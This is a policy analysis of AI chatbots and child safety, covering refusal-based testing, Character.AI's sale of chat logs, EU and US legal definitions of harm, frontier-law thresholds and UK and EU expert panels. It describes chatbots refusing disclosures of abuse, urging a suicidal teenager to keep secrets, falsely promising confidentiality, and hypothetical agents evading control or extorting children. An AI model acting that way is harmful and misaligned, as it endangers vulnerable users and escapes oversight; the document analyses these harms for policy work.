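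Many automated tests of child safety treat refusal as the safe answer. But a child who finally tells a chatbot about abuse, and is told that it cannot discuss the subject, may take longer to try again. Some tests also flag sensible questions. One benchmark, designed with classrooms in mind, could flag a child for asking what happens if someone drinks too much alcohol at a party, a question parents might be glad to see asked. A government that compared chatbots by how often they refused would therefore reward those that end such conversations soonest.

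The practitioners' emphasis on asking questions also makes Chu and colleagues' finding more important. They found that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions as the weeks went on, a decline that counting refusals would not detect.

The interviews cannot show how often chatbots reply badly, because the researchers deliberately picked contrasting replies. Each example was a single message and answer, so the practitioners did not judge changes that build up over a long conversation. The replies also came from models that are now more than a year old. The practitioners differed over what good support looks like in different circumstances, and Cha and colleagues treat the practitioners' judgement as one source of evidence among several. This makes their judgement harder to turn into a pass mark. Still, government testing would clearly improve if people like these read a sample of conversations,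 alongside an automated score. Expert panels and public consultations are another way to bring such experience into policy.

### Private conversations and company data

All these methods are limited because the conversations are private and companies hold them. Deng and colleagues built an imitation of Character.AI for their study because the company's terms of access and their own ethical duties prevented them from using the real one. Researchers who rely on donated transcripts or Reddit posts see only what users choose to share. Lawsuits can reveal complete conversations, but only in the few cases that families take to court.

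Companies face no such difficulty with their own records. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi told eSafety that they used people's past conversations to refine their models. Most users probably don't expect this. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two American consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me".

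Character.AI's bankruptcy showed how much such records are worth. State attorneys general say the company holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The opening bid, $10 million for the app and its user data, came from a company created the day before it became the bidder. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

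Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of the chat logs, and that the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) confirms that an investment firm won the consumer platform on 2 December for more than $32 million. The firm may therefore end up with a record of children's conversations that no regulator or university has been able to study.

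Giving officials the same access would be a poor solution, because teenagers who thought the government might read their chats would probably confide less, and some have nobody else to confide in. The FTC's request for monthly figures by age group is a better model, because the figures show patterns of heavy use without anyone reading a child's messages. Regulators could ask for such figures every year and publish them by company, which would also force companies to measure things they now ignore. Vetted researchers could study the content of conversations using samples with names removed, though people reveal so much about themselves in long chats that removing names would not make them anonymous.

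Even complete records would not show all of the harm. In eSafety's survey, 47% of children who had used a chatbot said it had made them feel something negative, such as worried, embarrassed or hopeless, while 85% said it had made them feel something good. Fewer than half of those who had felt bad had ever told the chatbot. The rest left no sign of it for a company to find, and the regulator learned of it only by asking them.

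## How governments name the harm and decide who counts as vulnerable

Once a government has found out about a harm, it still needs a law whose definition covers that harm. The definition usually also determines who counts as vulnerable. Governments have framed these harms in five ways: as exploitation of a weakness, unsuitable content, a harmful relationship, a faulty or misleading product, and a catastrophe.

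The same case can look very different under each approach. Suppose a 16-year-old girl who uses a general-purpose chatbot for homework tells it that she has been thinking about suicide and that her mother doesn't know. The chatbot replies kindly. It doesn't describe methods or urge her to die, but it suggests that her mother might not understand and that this can stay between them. She tells nobody and gets worse over the next few weeks.

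### Exploitation of a weakness

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, break the ban into four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
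- The system exploits a vulnerability that comes from age, disability or a social or economic situation.
- The exploitation has the aim or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the exploitation to the behaviour and the behaviour to the harm. The guidelines don't bind courts, but regulators will probably start from them.

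Age covers everyone under 18, partly because children are more likely to form attachments to AI and less able to judge the intentions behind it. It also covers older people, though the guidelines refer more narrowly to those who have lost some cognitive capacity or struggle with the technology. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment. Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef who had cognitive difficulties after a stroke, would probably have qualified on both grounds.

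The social and economic category includes people in extreme poverty, ethnic and religious minorities, migrants and refugees. It can also include people in temporary difficulty, such as those who have lost a job or fallen deep into debt. But it leaves out loneliness, on the grounds that anyone can be lonely. A recently widowed man of 40 who talks to a chatbot late into the night because he is lonely therefore has no protection under Article 5(1)(b).

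A person outside the groups listed in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act may still have some protection under Article 5(1)(a), which bans manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the target is. That ban is harder to apply because a regulator has to identify such a technique and show that it appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require proof of that impairment, on the assumption that people in the listed groups already find informed decisions harder to make.

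The European Commission interprets "exploit" as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way, and a harmful effect is enough even without intent. By contrast, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying systems with the intention of encouraging self-harm, an intention hardly any chatbot company has.

The EU's test is also limited because a system that serves disadvantaged people badly due to biased training data does not automatically exploit them. The ban would therefore mostly not cover the worse answers that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found for less educated users. It could apply if a company knew that its system unlawfully discriminated and was likely to cause serious harm, and did nothing about it.

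Under the guidelines, significant harm has no numerical threshold. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. They should also consider the victim, because a harm may be significant for a child but not for an adult. Bruises and passing discomfort normally don't qualify as significant harm, but the harm from a chatbot that encourages self-harm does. According to the guidelines, psychological harm is harder to measure and can build up unnoticed.

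The 16-year-old's case meets most of these conditions fairly easily. She is a child, she might well have told her mother if the chatbot had not discouraged her, and the likely harm is grave. The company's best defence would be that her age was irrelevant because its chatbot would have told a 45-year-old the same thing. Under the guidelines, exploitation that works regardless of a person's particular vulnerability is assessed under Article 5(1)(a) instead.

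The company might also argue that her distress had causes in her own life, and the guidelines excuse companies for outside causes they could not reasonably foresee or control. This defence is weak here, since she told the chatbot about her state and the complaint is about what it advised next. A regulator could reasonably bring the case but might lose it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is partly why the Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly.

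### Illegal or unsuitable content

A content rule applies only to what the system produced. An inspector can judge an image or a transcript without knowing who the user was or whether anyone was harmed, so the rule is comparatively easy to enforce. This kind of rule suits child sexual abuse material, which is illegal whoever receives it. The UK's Online Safety Act largely takes this approach for the services it covers.

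Such rules protect only children from lawful material, so they define vulnerability mostly by age. They protect adults in crisis from little other than illegal material.

The 16-year-old's conversation would probably pass. No message in it described a method or urged her to die, and "this can stay between us" would be harmless in a conversation about a surprise party. Walczak (2026), a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues in *From Age Gates to Accountability in AI Design* that the effects of AI on children are often "cumulative, subtle, and difficult to trace", and that rules about separate pieces of content handle them badly. The argument concerns features such as simulated empathy.

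Legislators could widen the definition to include any talk of suicide with a child. That would cover this conversation, but it would also push companies towards refusing the subject altogether. The child-protection practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed instead wanted chatbots to ask questions and point children towards a trusted adult.

### A harmful relationship

Here the harm is emotional dependence, or conduct that draws a user away from other people. China's measures on human-like AI and New York's law on chatbots for minors both partly regulate the relationship between the user and the AI. This framing suits the example better than a content rule. If a grown man told a girl to hide her suicidal thoughts from her mother, most parents would be alarmed by his role in her life, however mild his words were.

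Regulators have to tell a harmful attachment from an ordinary one. In its guidelines, the European Commission describes two companion apps that imitate human emotion. The first, an example of psychological harm, makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, possibly leading to suicidal behaviour. The second also keeps users more engaged but is unlikely to create unhealthy attachment, so it falls outside the ban. The two apps could look identical at launch and differ only in their effects on users, which would emerge later, perhaps after months. Researchers still have trouble showing how much of such a change a chatbot caused.

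A rule that applied only once a user became dependent would not cover this conversation either. The girl had used the chatbot for homework, and that evening may have been the first time she told it anything personal. A ban on particular conduct, such as discouraging a child from seeking help, would apply from the first evening, and a tester could check for that conduct before the chatbot's release.

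Companies and some politicians worry that relationship rules go too far. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, saying it was so broad that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, which reports the veto, also gives the opposite complaint, that such rules protect too few people. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, says that flattery also draws in adults, who are "equally vulnerable to manipulation and persuasion". If Livingstone is right, a ban on emotionally manipulative chatbots that covers only minors leaves out many of the people who need it.

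### A defective or deceptive product

Product liability law concerns the product and consumer law concerns the company's conduct, so neither requires the victim to belong to a vulnerable group. Both can apply to a small companion service as easily as to a frontier developer, and several US states have already used consumer law against OpenAI.

EU consumer law is in one respect easier to use than Article 5(1)(b), because it does not require significant harm. The European Commission explains that a regulator need only show that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction, not that anyone's behaviour changed.

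That focus on transactions is a problem in the 16-year-old's case, since keeping a secret from her mother didn't involve a purchase. A regulator would have to argue that the chatbot's reply kept her using the service, or that the company misled the family about the chatbot's safety. The case would be much stronger if the company had advertised alerts to parents and none arrived. A company that promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception, even if its chatbot were more dangerous.

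Product liability deals with the reply more directly. The girl's family could argue that a safer design was available, such as one that gave her a crisis line and encouraged her to tell an adult, and the company chose not to use it. But they would have to prove that the missing safeguard made her condition worse, and they could sue only after the injury.

Safety standards could apply earlier. *The National AI Plan & Children's rights* (Farthing, 2026) reports on a workshop of 16 Australian experts in children's rights, consumer law, online safety and AI safety. They discussed safety standards and liability for AI products, product safety duties for the online marketplaces that sell them, and an ombudsman to whom families could complain. A family could then ask the ombudsman to have a dangerous feature removed without first winning damages.

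### Catastrophic risk

California's frontier safety law sets its threshold far above any harm to one person. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

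- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition. Legislators amended the act to use California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains.

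Harm to one child can never meet this threshold, however severe. Harm to many children in separate conversations probably can't either. Suppose a faulty update made a chatbot encourage secrecy in thousands of suicidal teenagers, and 60 of them died over the following year. Lawyers could argue about whether the update was a single incident. The chatbot would still have to do something on the list, and California law treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime from murder. An AI agent that on its own initiative blackmailed children with faked images would come closer, because extortion is on the list, but more than 50 people would still have to die or suffer serious injury in one incident.

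A single death can also matter under both laws because developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include a death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights. Neither law defines loss of control. The phrase more naturally describes a model that escapes oversight than one that only answers messages, as the girl's chatbot did. Her family might still argue that the chatbot was out of control because it ignored its developer's rules on suicide.

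The EU has no such number. Its AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers to meet the Act's mandatory duties.

Developers who sign the code must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must then keep assessing and reducing the risks until all are acceptable. The code's examples of risks to consider include some that are relevant to children and other vulnerable people, such as risks to public mental health, child sexual abuse material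 and intimate images made without consent.

The code defines harmful manipulation as targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, which does not describe a conversation with one schoolgirl. Encouraging secrecy isn't specific to frontier AI either, since a much older chatbot could do it. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier AI. If the Commission agreed, developers could drop most conversational harms from their assessments.

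The code's reporting rules are much more useful to a single victim. A signatory must report a death if its model contributed directly or indirectly, or if the signatory thinks the model is reasonably likely to have done so. It must also report within 15 days any serious harm to one person's mental health.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | No number; must be able to spread at scale |
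| When one death is reportable | Loss of control, or unauthorised access to weights | Same | The model contributed, even indirectly |
| Usual deadline for that report | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |

If the girl died and the company suspected that its chatbot had played a part, the code would require a report to the EU's AI Office, while the two American laws almost certainly would not. But the company would first have to learn of her death. Signatories are supposed to check police and media reports, social media and research for incidents, but a family that never opened her chat history would have no reason to connect her death to the chatbot.

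The high American threshold is defensible because these laws deal with disasters that nobody could pay compensation for afterwards, and families can still use other laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that its duties add to those under other laws, though it gives private citizens no right to sue under it.

California is unlikely to revisit the threshold soon. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers, but this duty doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, the office that runs the law can recommend any change to it in annual reports starting in 2028.

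### Whether child safety belongs in frontier safety law

The argument for joining the two is that both call for the same methods. Whether the danger is a bioweapon or a teenager's suicide, a government wants companies to test products before release, publish their plans, let outsiders check them and report what goes wrong. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, told Transformer that chatbots should have to pass safety tests, as children's car seats do. The original version of AB 1064 would have required safety audits. Weiss thinks auditors who looked for any harm a product could do would find dangers to everyone.

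There is also a political argument for focusing on children. Polls cited by Transformer found that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the technology industry's growth, and that 78% of people in Britain want safety checks on AI products before children can use them. Catastrophic risk is more abstract, and people who campaign to reduce it could benefit from rules that legislators pass for children.

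Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, welcomes the attention to children but worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". For example, one state might penalise any discussion of suicide with a minor, while another might require a chatbot to keep talking until it has referred the child to help. A company serving both states would have an incentive to choose the behaviour with less legal risk, which may not be the one that helps the child.

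Brundage prefers a federal law that requires transparency about companies' safety and security practices and audits of how well those practices work, with risks to children as one part. This is an argument for addressing child safety within a broader law, and the worry about a patchwork of laws is mainly a reason not to pass child safety laws one at a time.

But a single law would have trouble covering the right companies. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies qualify. Character.AI, which did worst in the Singapore regulator's tests of suicidal conversations, is far smaller than any of them. A child safety chapter with the same thresholds would miss companies like it. Legislators could set a lower threshold for that chapter, but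 the law would then be something of a patchwork, with different chapters covering different companies.

The audits would share less than Weiss's comparison suggests. A team checking whether a model helps with bioweapons needs biologists and, ideally, access to a version without safeguards, while a team checking how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager needs clinicians and the finished product, including its memory, age settings and alerts to parents. The EU code covers models, not the products built on them, although it asks developers to take the surrounding software into account. But both kinds of audit can use the same legal framework, such as rules on auditors' independence and protection for employees who raise concerns.

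In early 2026, the Utah Legislature considered the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), known as HB 286, which would have required certain developers to publish and carry out both a public safety plan and a child protection plan. The bill would also have required them to publish summaries of risk assessments, and it would have protected whistleblowers. According to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, AI experts and child safety groups helped draft the bill.

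On 12 February the White House sent Utah's lawmakers a one-sentence memo calling HB 286, an AI regulation bill, "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda (White House, *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials were also pressing the bill's Republican sponsor to abandon it. The bill then stalled, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

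The White House's opposition to the Utah bill was notable because, as Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) points out, a presidential order of December 2025 had hinted that the administration would spare state child safety laws when it overrode other state AI rules. The bill failed despite its child protection plan. Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026) reported that Utah's legislators were still advancing other protections for children. This suggests that child safety can lose some of its political advantage when a bill combines it with other AI rules. However, this is only one bill, and the memo did not explain which part the White House objected to.

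States could get part of the benefit without merging the laws. California and New York could keep the 50-person threshold for catastrophic risk and also require developers to report any death or serious injury they reasonably suspect their model contributed to. The EU code already includes this kind of reporting. State officials would then have a record of individual cases without anyone having to classify a teenager's death as a catastrophe.

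### Children as a protected group

Walczak proposes a different legal basis, taken from discrimination law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. The organisation responsible can defend the practice as necessary for a legitimate purpose, but the defence fails if there is a less harmful way to achieve that purpose. Courts and scholars have applied the doctrine to race, sex and disability. Walczak would extend it to children who use AI and require developers to show that no safer design was reasonably available.

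For the 16-year-old, this would shift the argument from one reply to the chatbot's design. The company gave every user the same warm, agreeable chatbot. If that design harmed children more than adults, the company would have to explain why it could not have given teenagers a version that encouraged them to talk to someone they trust. Nobody would have to prove intent, find a forbidden sentence or show that she was dependent.

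The test would require showing that children fare worse than adults, so a chatbot that harmed both equally would pass. The evidence for such a comparison barely exists. Companies often don't know their users' ages, and participants in the best trial so far were about 40 on average. The comparison might not show that teenagers fare worse, since young adults were among the groups with the lowest safety scores in Shen and colleagues' simulations. American legislators may also resist the idea, as Texas's AI law bans discrimination only when it is intentional.

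The Australian workshop started from children's rights. Farthing objects to treating children mainly as people at risk, or as risks to manage, and argues that they have rights that companies and governments must uphold. The paper calls for the mandate of Australia's planned AI Safety Institute to include children's safety, privacy and participation from the outset, and for children to help design the research.

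These rights can conflict, as they would for the 16-year-old. An automatic alert to her mother whenever she mentions suicide might help keep her safe, but she may never mention it if she knows about the alert or if her home life is part of the problem.

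## How outside experts are consulted

Few officials who draft definitions of harm have treated suicidal teenagers or trained language models, so governments consult outside experts. In 2026 the UK and the EU each set up a panel on children's lives online. Both then announced age limits that the experts' published advice only partly supported.

### Five forms of consultation and five tests

In an open call, a ministry publishes questions and anyone can answer. This can draw answers from people officials would not think to invite, such as a foster carer who has watched a child grow attached to a chatbot, but only if those people hear about the call and have time to respond. A government that wants the research weighed usually appoints a panel of specialists, and its choice of members can shape the advice it gets.

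Witnesses testify before legislators at public hearings. In September 2025, parents of two teenagers who had died by suicide told a US Senate subcommittee about their sons' long conversations with chatbots. Six weeks later, the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, and other senators introduced a bill to keep minors from using AI companions. Testimony like this can move legislators in a way surveys rarely do, though it can't show how common such cases are.

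Some governments let industry write the first draft of the rules. Australian trade associations drafted the codes on age-restricted material that took effect in March 2026. The regulator, eSafety, can refuse to register a code that doesn't protect people enough and write a binding standard instead, as it did with two earlier codes in 2023. Companies know what their systems can do, but they prefer duties they can easily meet, so the arrangement works only if the regulator is willing to reject weak codes.

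A company can also appoint its own council of advisers. They may see a product before its release, but the company is free to ignore their advice.

Five tests help to show whether a consultation was worth much:

- Timing: did the advice arrive while the decision was still open?
- Independence: who chose the advisers, who can dismiss them, and what interests do they have?
- Access to data: could they see more than the published research?
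- Publication: can outsiders read the advice, and could they read it in time to use it?
- Traceable effect: did a decision change because of it?

The last test is the hardest to apply, because a government that follows its advisers may have agreed with them all along.

### The UK's 116,000 responses

The UK government's consultation on children's lives online ran from 2 March to 26 May 2026 and received 116,211 responses through seven routes.

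| Route | Responses | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and carer survey | 39,116 | Anyone who chose to |
| Campaign emails | 33,141 | Supporters of organised campaigns |
| Full consultation survey | 24,534 | Anyone who chose to |
| Children and young people's panel survey | 9,017 | A nationally representative sample |
| Children and young people's survey | 5,113 | Anyone who chose to |
| Parent and carer panel survey | 5,011 | A nationally representative sample |
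| Individual emails | 279 | Mostly organisations and companies |

Only the two panel surveys, about 12% of the total, can show what parents or young people in general think. The campaign emails were identical or nearly identical, which makes them a better measure of how many supporters a campaign can reach than of general opinion. Some people may also have answered more than once.

The answers depended heavily on who took part. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the consultation, reports the results of the full survey in its *Summary of evidence document* (2026). When asked to compare the benefits and risks of children being online and using social media, 52% of respondents said the risks strongly outweighed the benefits. The figure was 72% among parents, which implies about 35% among everyone else. A few thousand more or fewer parents would therefore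 have changed the overall result, even if nobody's views had changed. Poorer families were also underrepresented.

In the past, teams of civil servants spent months reading the free-text answers to a large consultation. This time they used Consult, an AI tool the government built to find common themes and count how many responses mention each one. Officials compared the themes with actual responses, corrected inaccurate themes and discarded irrelevant or repetitive ones.

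Officials also ran the tool halfway through, on roughly the first 12,000 responses, and used the themes it found to guide the analysis of the full set. An argument that appeared only in later responses could have been missed. As a precaution, officials separately reviewed detailed responses that fitted no existing theme, and they read all 279 individual emails themselves. These checks are sensible, though the first relies on the tool to identify responses that don't fit.

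UK ministers announced their main decisions on 15 June, 20 days after the consultation closed. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword to the government's full response in July that nine in ten parents had backed a ban on social media for under-16s. She did not say there whether that figure came from the representative survey or the open one, which matters because DSIT had warned that the open surveys could not measure national support for a policy.

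### The panel under Russell Viner

The consultation paper promised a panel of academics, but DSIT had not yet appointed one. A minister said on 19 March, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), that the department had taken advice on the panel's makeup from the Government Office for Science and from researchers. The panel first met on 5 May, nine weeks after the consultation opened and three weeks before it closed.

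DSIT's *Expert Panel for Growing up in an Online World* lists nine members, all academics. Russell Viner, a professor at University College London, chairs the panel. The other members include Amy Orben, who studies digital technology at Cambridge, the psychiatrist Bernadka Dubicka and the social psychologist Sonia Livingstone.

The panel's job was to advise on the evidence, including evidence on AI chatbots, and to challenge how DSIT used it. DSIT's *Terms of reference for the Growing Up in the Online World* (2026) describes the panel as independent but gives the department considerable control over it. DSIT appoints the chair, runs the secretariat and can stand down members or the whole panel, for instance if ministers change direction. Members may not publish their own reports or discuss the meetings with outsiders without permission.

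In return, DSIT has to consider and respond to the panel's advice, even when it can't follow it. The secretariat keeps a log of each recommendation and the department's response. The log would be the best evidence of whether the panel changed anything, but the terms require DSIT to share it only internally.

Members declared their interests in the *Register of interests for the members of the Expert Panel* (2026). Viner was chief scientific adviser at the Department for Education until January 2026, two months before the consultation opened. Peter Etchells earns royalties from a book on screen time and has written an article arguing that people are not addicted to their phones. Dubicka has campaigned for online safety through the Royal College of Psychiatrists for ten years. Experts who have never taken a position on this subject are hard to find, and a panel with members on both sides is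 better than one whose members all agree.

Nobody declared money from a technology company. However, the register has no heading for research grants, even though the minister had been asked specifically about research funding in a parliamentary question. DSIT published the register and the terms of reference on 26 May, the day the consultation closed.

### What the panel advised and what ministers decided

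The panel's minutes, *Expert Panel for Growing up in the Online World* (2026), show that members doubted whether "addiction" was the right word for most heavy use of technology. Clinical addiction involves serious damage to someone's education, relationships or daily life. Teenagers who call themselves addicted may mean that they use their phones more than they would like or find it hard to stop. Members preferred the terms "persuasive" or "habit-forming" design, but recognised that "addiction" carries more weight in law because it implies harm and corporate responsibility.

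In its July response, the government mostly uses the term "persuasive design". The panel may have influenced this choice, but the government had apparently asked people which features were "persuasive" in its consultation, before the panel existed. The government also promises action on "design features which lead to addiction and compulsive use", a phrase the panel would probably have rejected.

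On age, a subgroup that met on 5 June found "no clear evidence for a single optimal threshold or intervention". Ten days later, ministers announced that they would ban social media companies from offering their services to anyone under 16.

The two positions are compatible. A lack of evidence for any particular age doesn't make 16 the wrong choice, and a law that restricts a service by age has to set a specific one. The panel accepted at its first meeting that policy needs clear ages even where academics disagree about them. But the published advice gives no reason to prefer 16 to 15 or 14. It also includes a warning that bans can cut children off from support and encourage them to look for ways round the rules.

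Some later decisions are closer to the panel's advice. Members had discussed the risk of a "cliff edge", where a teenager goes from no access to full access on a birthday. They thought gradual access might help, though the evidence was very limited. In July the government announced milder default limits for 16- and 17-year-olds to avoid such a jump. It also decided to turn personalised feeds off by default for this age group. The panel had suggested that removing personalisation might reduce use more than changes such as switching off notifications.

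Both decisions are still hard to attribute to the panel. The July response attributes the worry about a cliff edge to children, families, charities and industry. It supports the overnight limits by citing a pilot with more than 300 families, some of whom tried a curfew from 9pm to 7am. The families reported better sleep, but the government adopted different hours, midnight to 6am, and made them optional.

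The panel's most persistent complaint was that it could not establish which features keep children online, or what harm they do, because companies hold the records and the panel had no power to demand them. Ofcom can demand them from services covered by the Online Safety Act. If the panel could draft some of the questions in Ofcom's information orders, the government would get better advice for very little money. Research funded by the Wellcome Trust will follow tens of thousands of teenagers after the social media ban begins, but that evidence will come too late to inform the decision on the ban.

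DSIT published the minutes on 15 June, the day of the announcement. It deserves some credit for publishing them, since its terms of reference describe meeting summaries as internal documents. But outsiders could not have used the panel's doubts to question ministers before they decided. The panel's third full meeting was only five days before the announcement, which left little time for its advice to change such a large decision.

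### The panel's later task on chatbot breaks

AI chatbots barely feature in these minutes, though they were part of the panel's remit. Members noted that chatbots may be risky when users prefer agreeable replies or treat the chatbot as an authority. They added that AI may bring significant benefits, such as help with education.

According to the July response to the consultation, 80% of those who answered the full survey saw particular risks where chatbots mimic friendship, as did 68% of 16-to-21-year-olds who answered the young people's survey. Of the younger group, 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. The government concluded that chatbots should have to introduce regular breaks for all under-18s, and said it would ask experts, including Viner's panel, how frequent and how long the breaks should be.

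It would have been reasonable to ask the panel first whether breaks work. According to its minutes, some experimental evidence suggests that a pause before opening an app reduces use, but the effect on wellbeing was unclear. Tools that limit use often have little long-term effect, and people may compensate by using the app more afterwards. Most of this evidence is about social media. The closest figure for chatbots comes from OpenAI, on its own break reminders, and has no comparison group.

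A break after an hour on a chatbot could help a 14-year-old who has been talking to an imaginary boyfriend since dinner. But unlike a break from a video feed, it could also interrupt a child who has just admitted to wanting to die, before the chatbot has given a helpline number. The panel includes a child psychiatrist who could help write an exception for such cases. The panel's first term was due to end in August 2026, so the new task implied that ministers would extend it.

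### The EU's special panel

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the EU's panel in September 2025. Its co-chairs were Jörg Fegert, a child psychiatrist at Ulm University Hospital, and Maria Melchior, a research director at France's national institute for health research. The panel met on 5 March, 16 April and 16 June 2026, and the co-chairs delivered their report on 13 July.

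The European Commission's child safety panel was closer to three workshops than to a fixed group working towards a shared view. The Commission's *Special panel on child safety online* page lists 24 participants at the first meeting, 28 at the second and 29 at the third. Only Servane Mouton, a neurologist, and Marta Gonçalves, a youth ambassador from Portugal, are on all three lists. Livingstone, who also sits on the UK panel, is on the first list only.

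This arrangement brought in a wide range of people, including psychiatrists, lawyers, parents' groups and regulators from Brazil and Australia. The drawback is that readers cannot tell how many of them agree with the conclusions. Fegert and Melchior (2026) state in *Child safety online* that they alone are responsible for the recommendations.

The co-chairs were close to the institution they advised. They were special advisers to von der Leyen, who attended panel meetings. Commission staff hosted them, coordinated work on the report, supplied legal expertise and edited the English text. Fegert and Melchior acknowledge this help at length, and there is no sign that officials dictated the conclusions. But these ties would have made it awkward for them to advise against an age limit.

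No one on the participant lists represents a technology company, though the co-chairs met industry separately. Campaign groups were better represented, and the children's rights group 5Rights had someone at every meeting. Praise from participants is weak evidence that the report is right, because they helped to shape it. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the ‘Child safety online’ report* (2026), on behalf of more than 140 organisations and experts, commended the report and noted how closely it matched what civil society had asked for. Another participant praised it in Child Helpline International's *CHI Welcomes Recommendations Placing Children’s Rights and Platform Responsibility at the Centre*.

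Like their British counterparts, the co-chairs had no special access to company data. They describe the European evidence as largely correlational and call for randomised trials and studies that follow children for ten years or more. They also want stricter enforcement of the Digital Services Act provision that lets vetted researchers request data from online platforms. This could help researchers study chatbots built into social networks, but the provision might not cover separate companion apps in which users talk only to the chatbot, because the act applies to services that carry other people's content.

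The EU did much better than the UK on publication. Its experts' full report, with references and a list of participants, was public two months before the Commission proposed a law, which gave critics time to respond. Four days after the report came out, Meineck (2026) argued in *Wissenschaftlicher Anstrich für Alterskontrollen*, an article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, that the report had serious flaws on age checks and gave them a scientific veneer.

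### The dispute over 13 and 15

Fegert and Melchior recommended an EU-wide restriction for children under 13. It would cover social media and other risky services, including AI companions, with exceptions for education and for supervised use that a parent has allowed. Countries could set a higher age. The co-chairs also advised that no minor should use human-like AI companions without supervision.

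They chose 13 mainly for developmental reasons. They say children aged 10 to 12 are especially sensitive to comparison with their peers, just as recommendation systems begin to intensify it. They also cite research suggesting that children who get their first smartphone at 12 may face a higher risk of depression a year later than those who get one at 13. This is weak evidence for a precise age, and it concerns phones, which children use for much more than chatbots.

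The co-chairs present the age limit as a precaution, to stay in place until companies show that their services are safe. They don't claim that age limits work well. They acknowledge that most minors have found ways round bans in countries such as Australia, although some have left social media and gained time for sport and friends. The precautionary argument is easier to defend than the claim that children become ready for social media at 13.

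Several governments wanted a higher age. According to *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday* (Stanciuc, 2026), Spain and the European Parliament had called for 16 and France for 15 or lower, while Estonia and Belgium resisted an age-based approach. By 14 September, three days before the Commission was due to present its proposal, the choice was between 13 and 15. The next day, Euronews' *Leak* (2026) reported that the draft would keep under-15s off social media unless their parents agreed.

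The final proposal combined the two ages. Under the plan described in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026), children under 13 would have no access to social media, those aged 13 and 14 could use a parent-managed "mini account" for up to an hour a day, and teenagers could open their own accounts from 15. The line at 15 looks like a concession to France, since the co-chairs had treated 13-to-15-year-olds as one group with similar needs.

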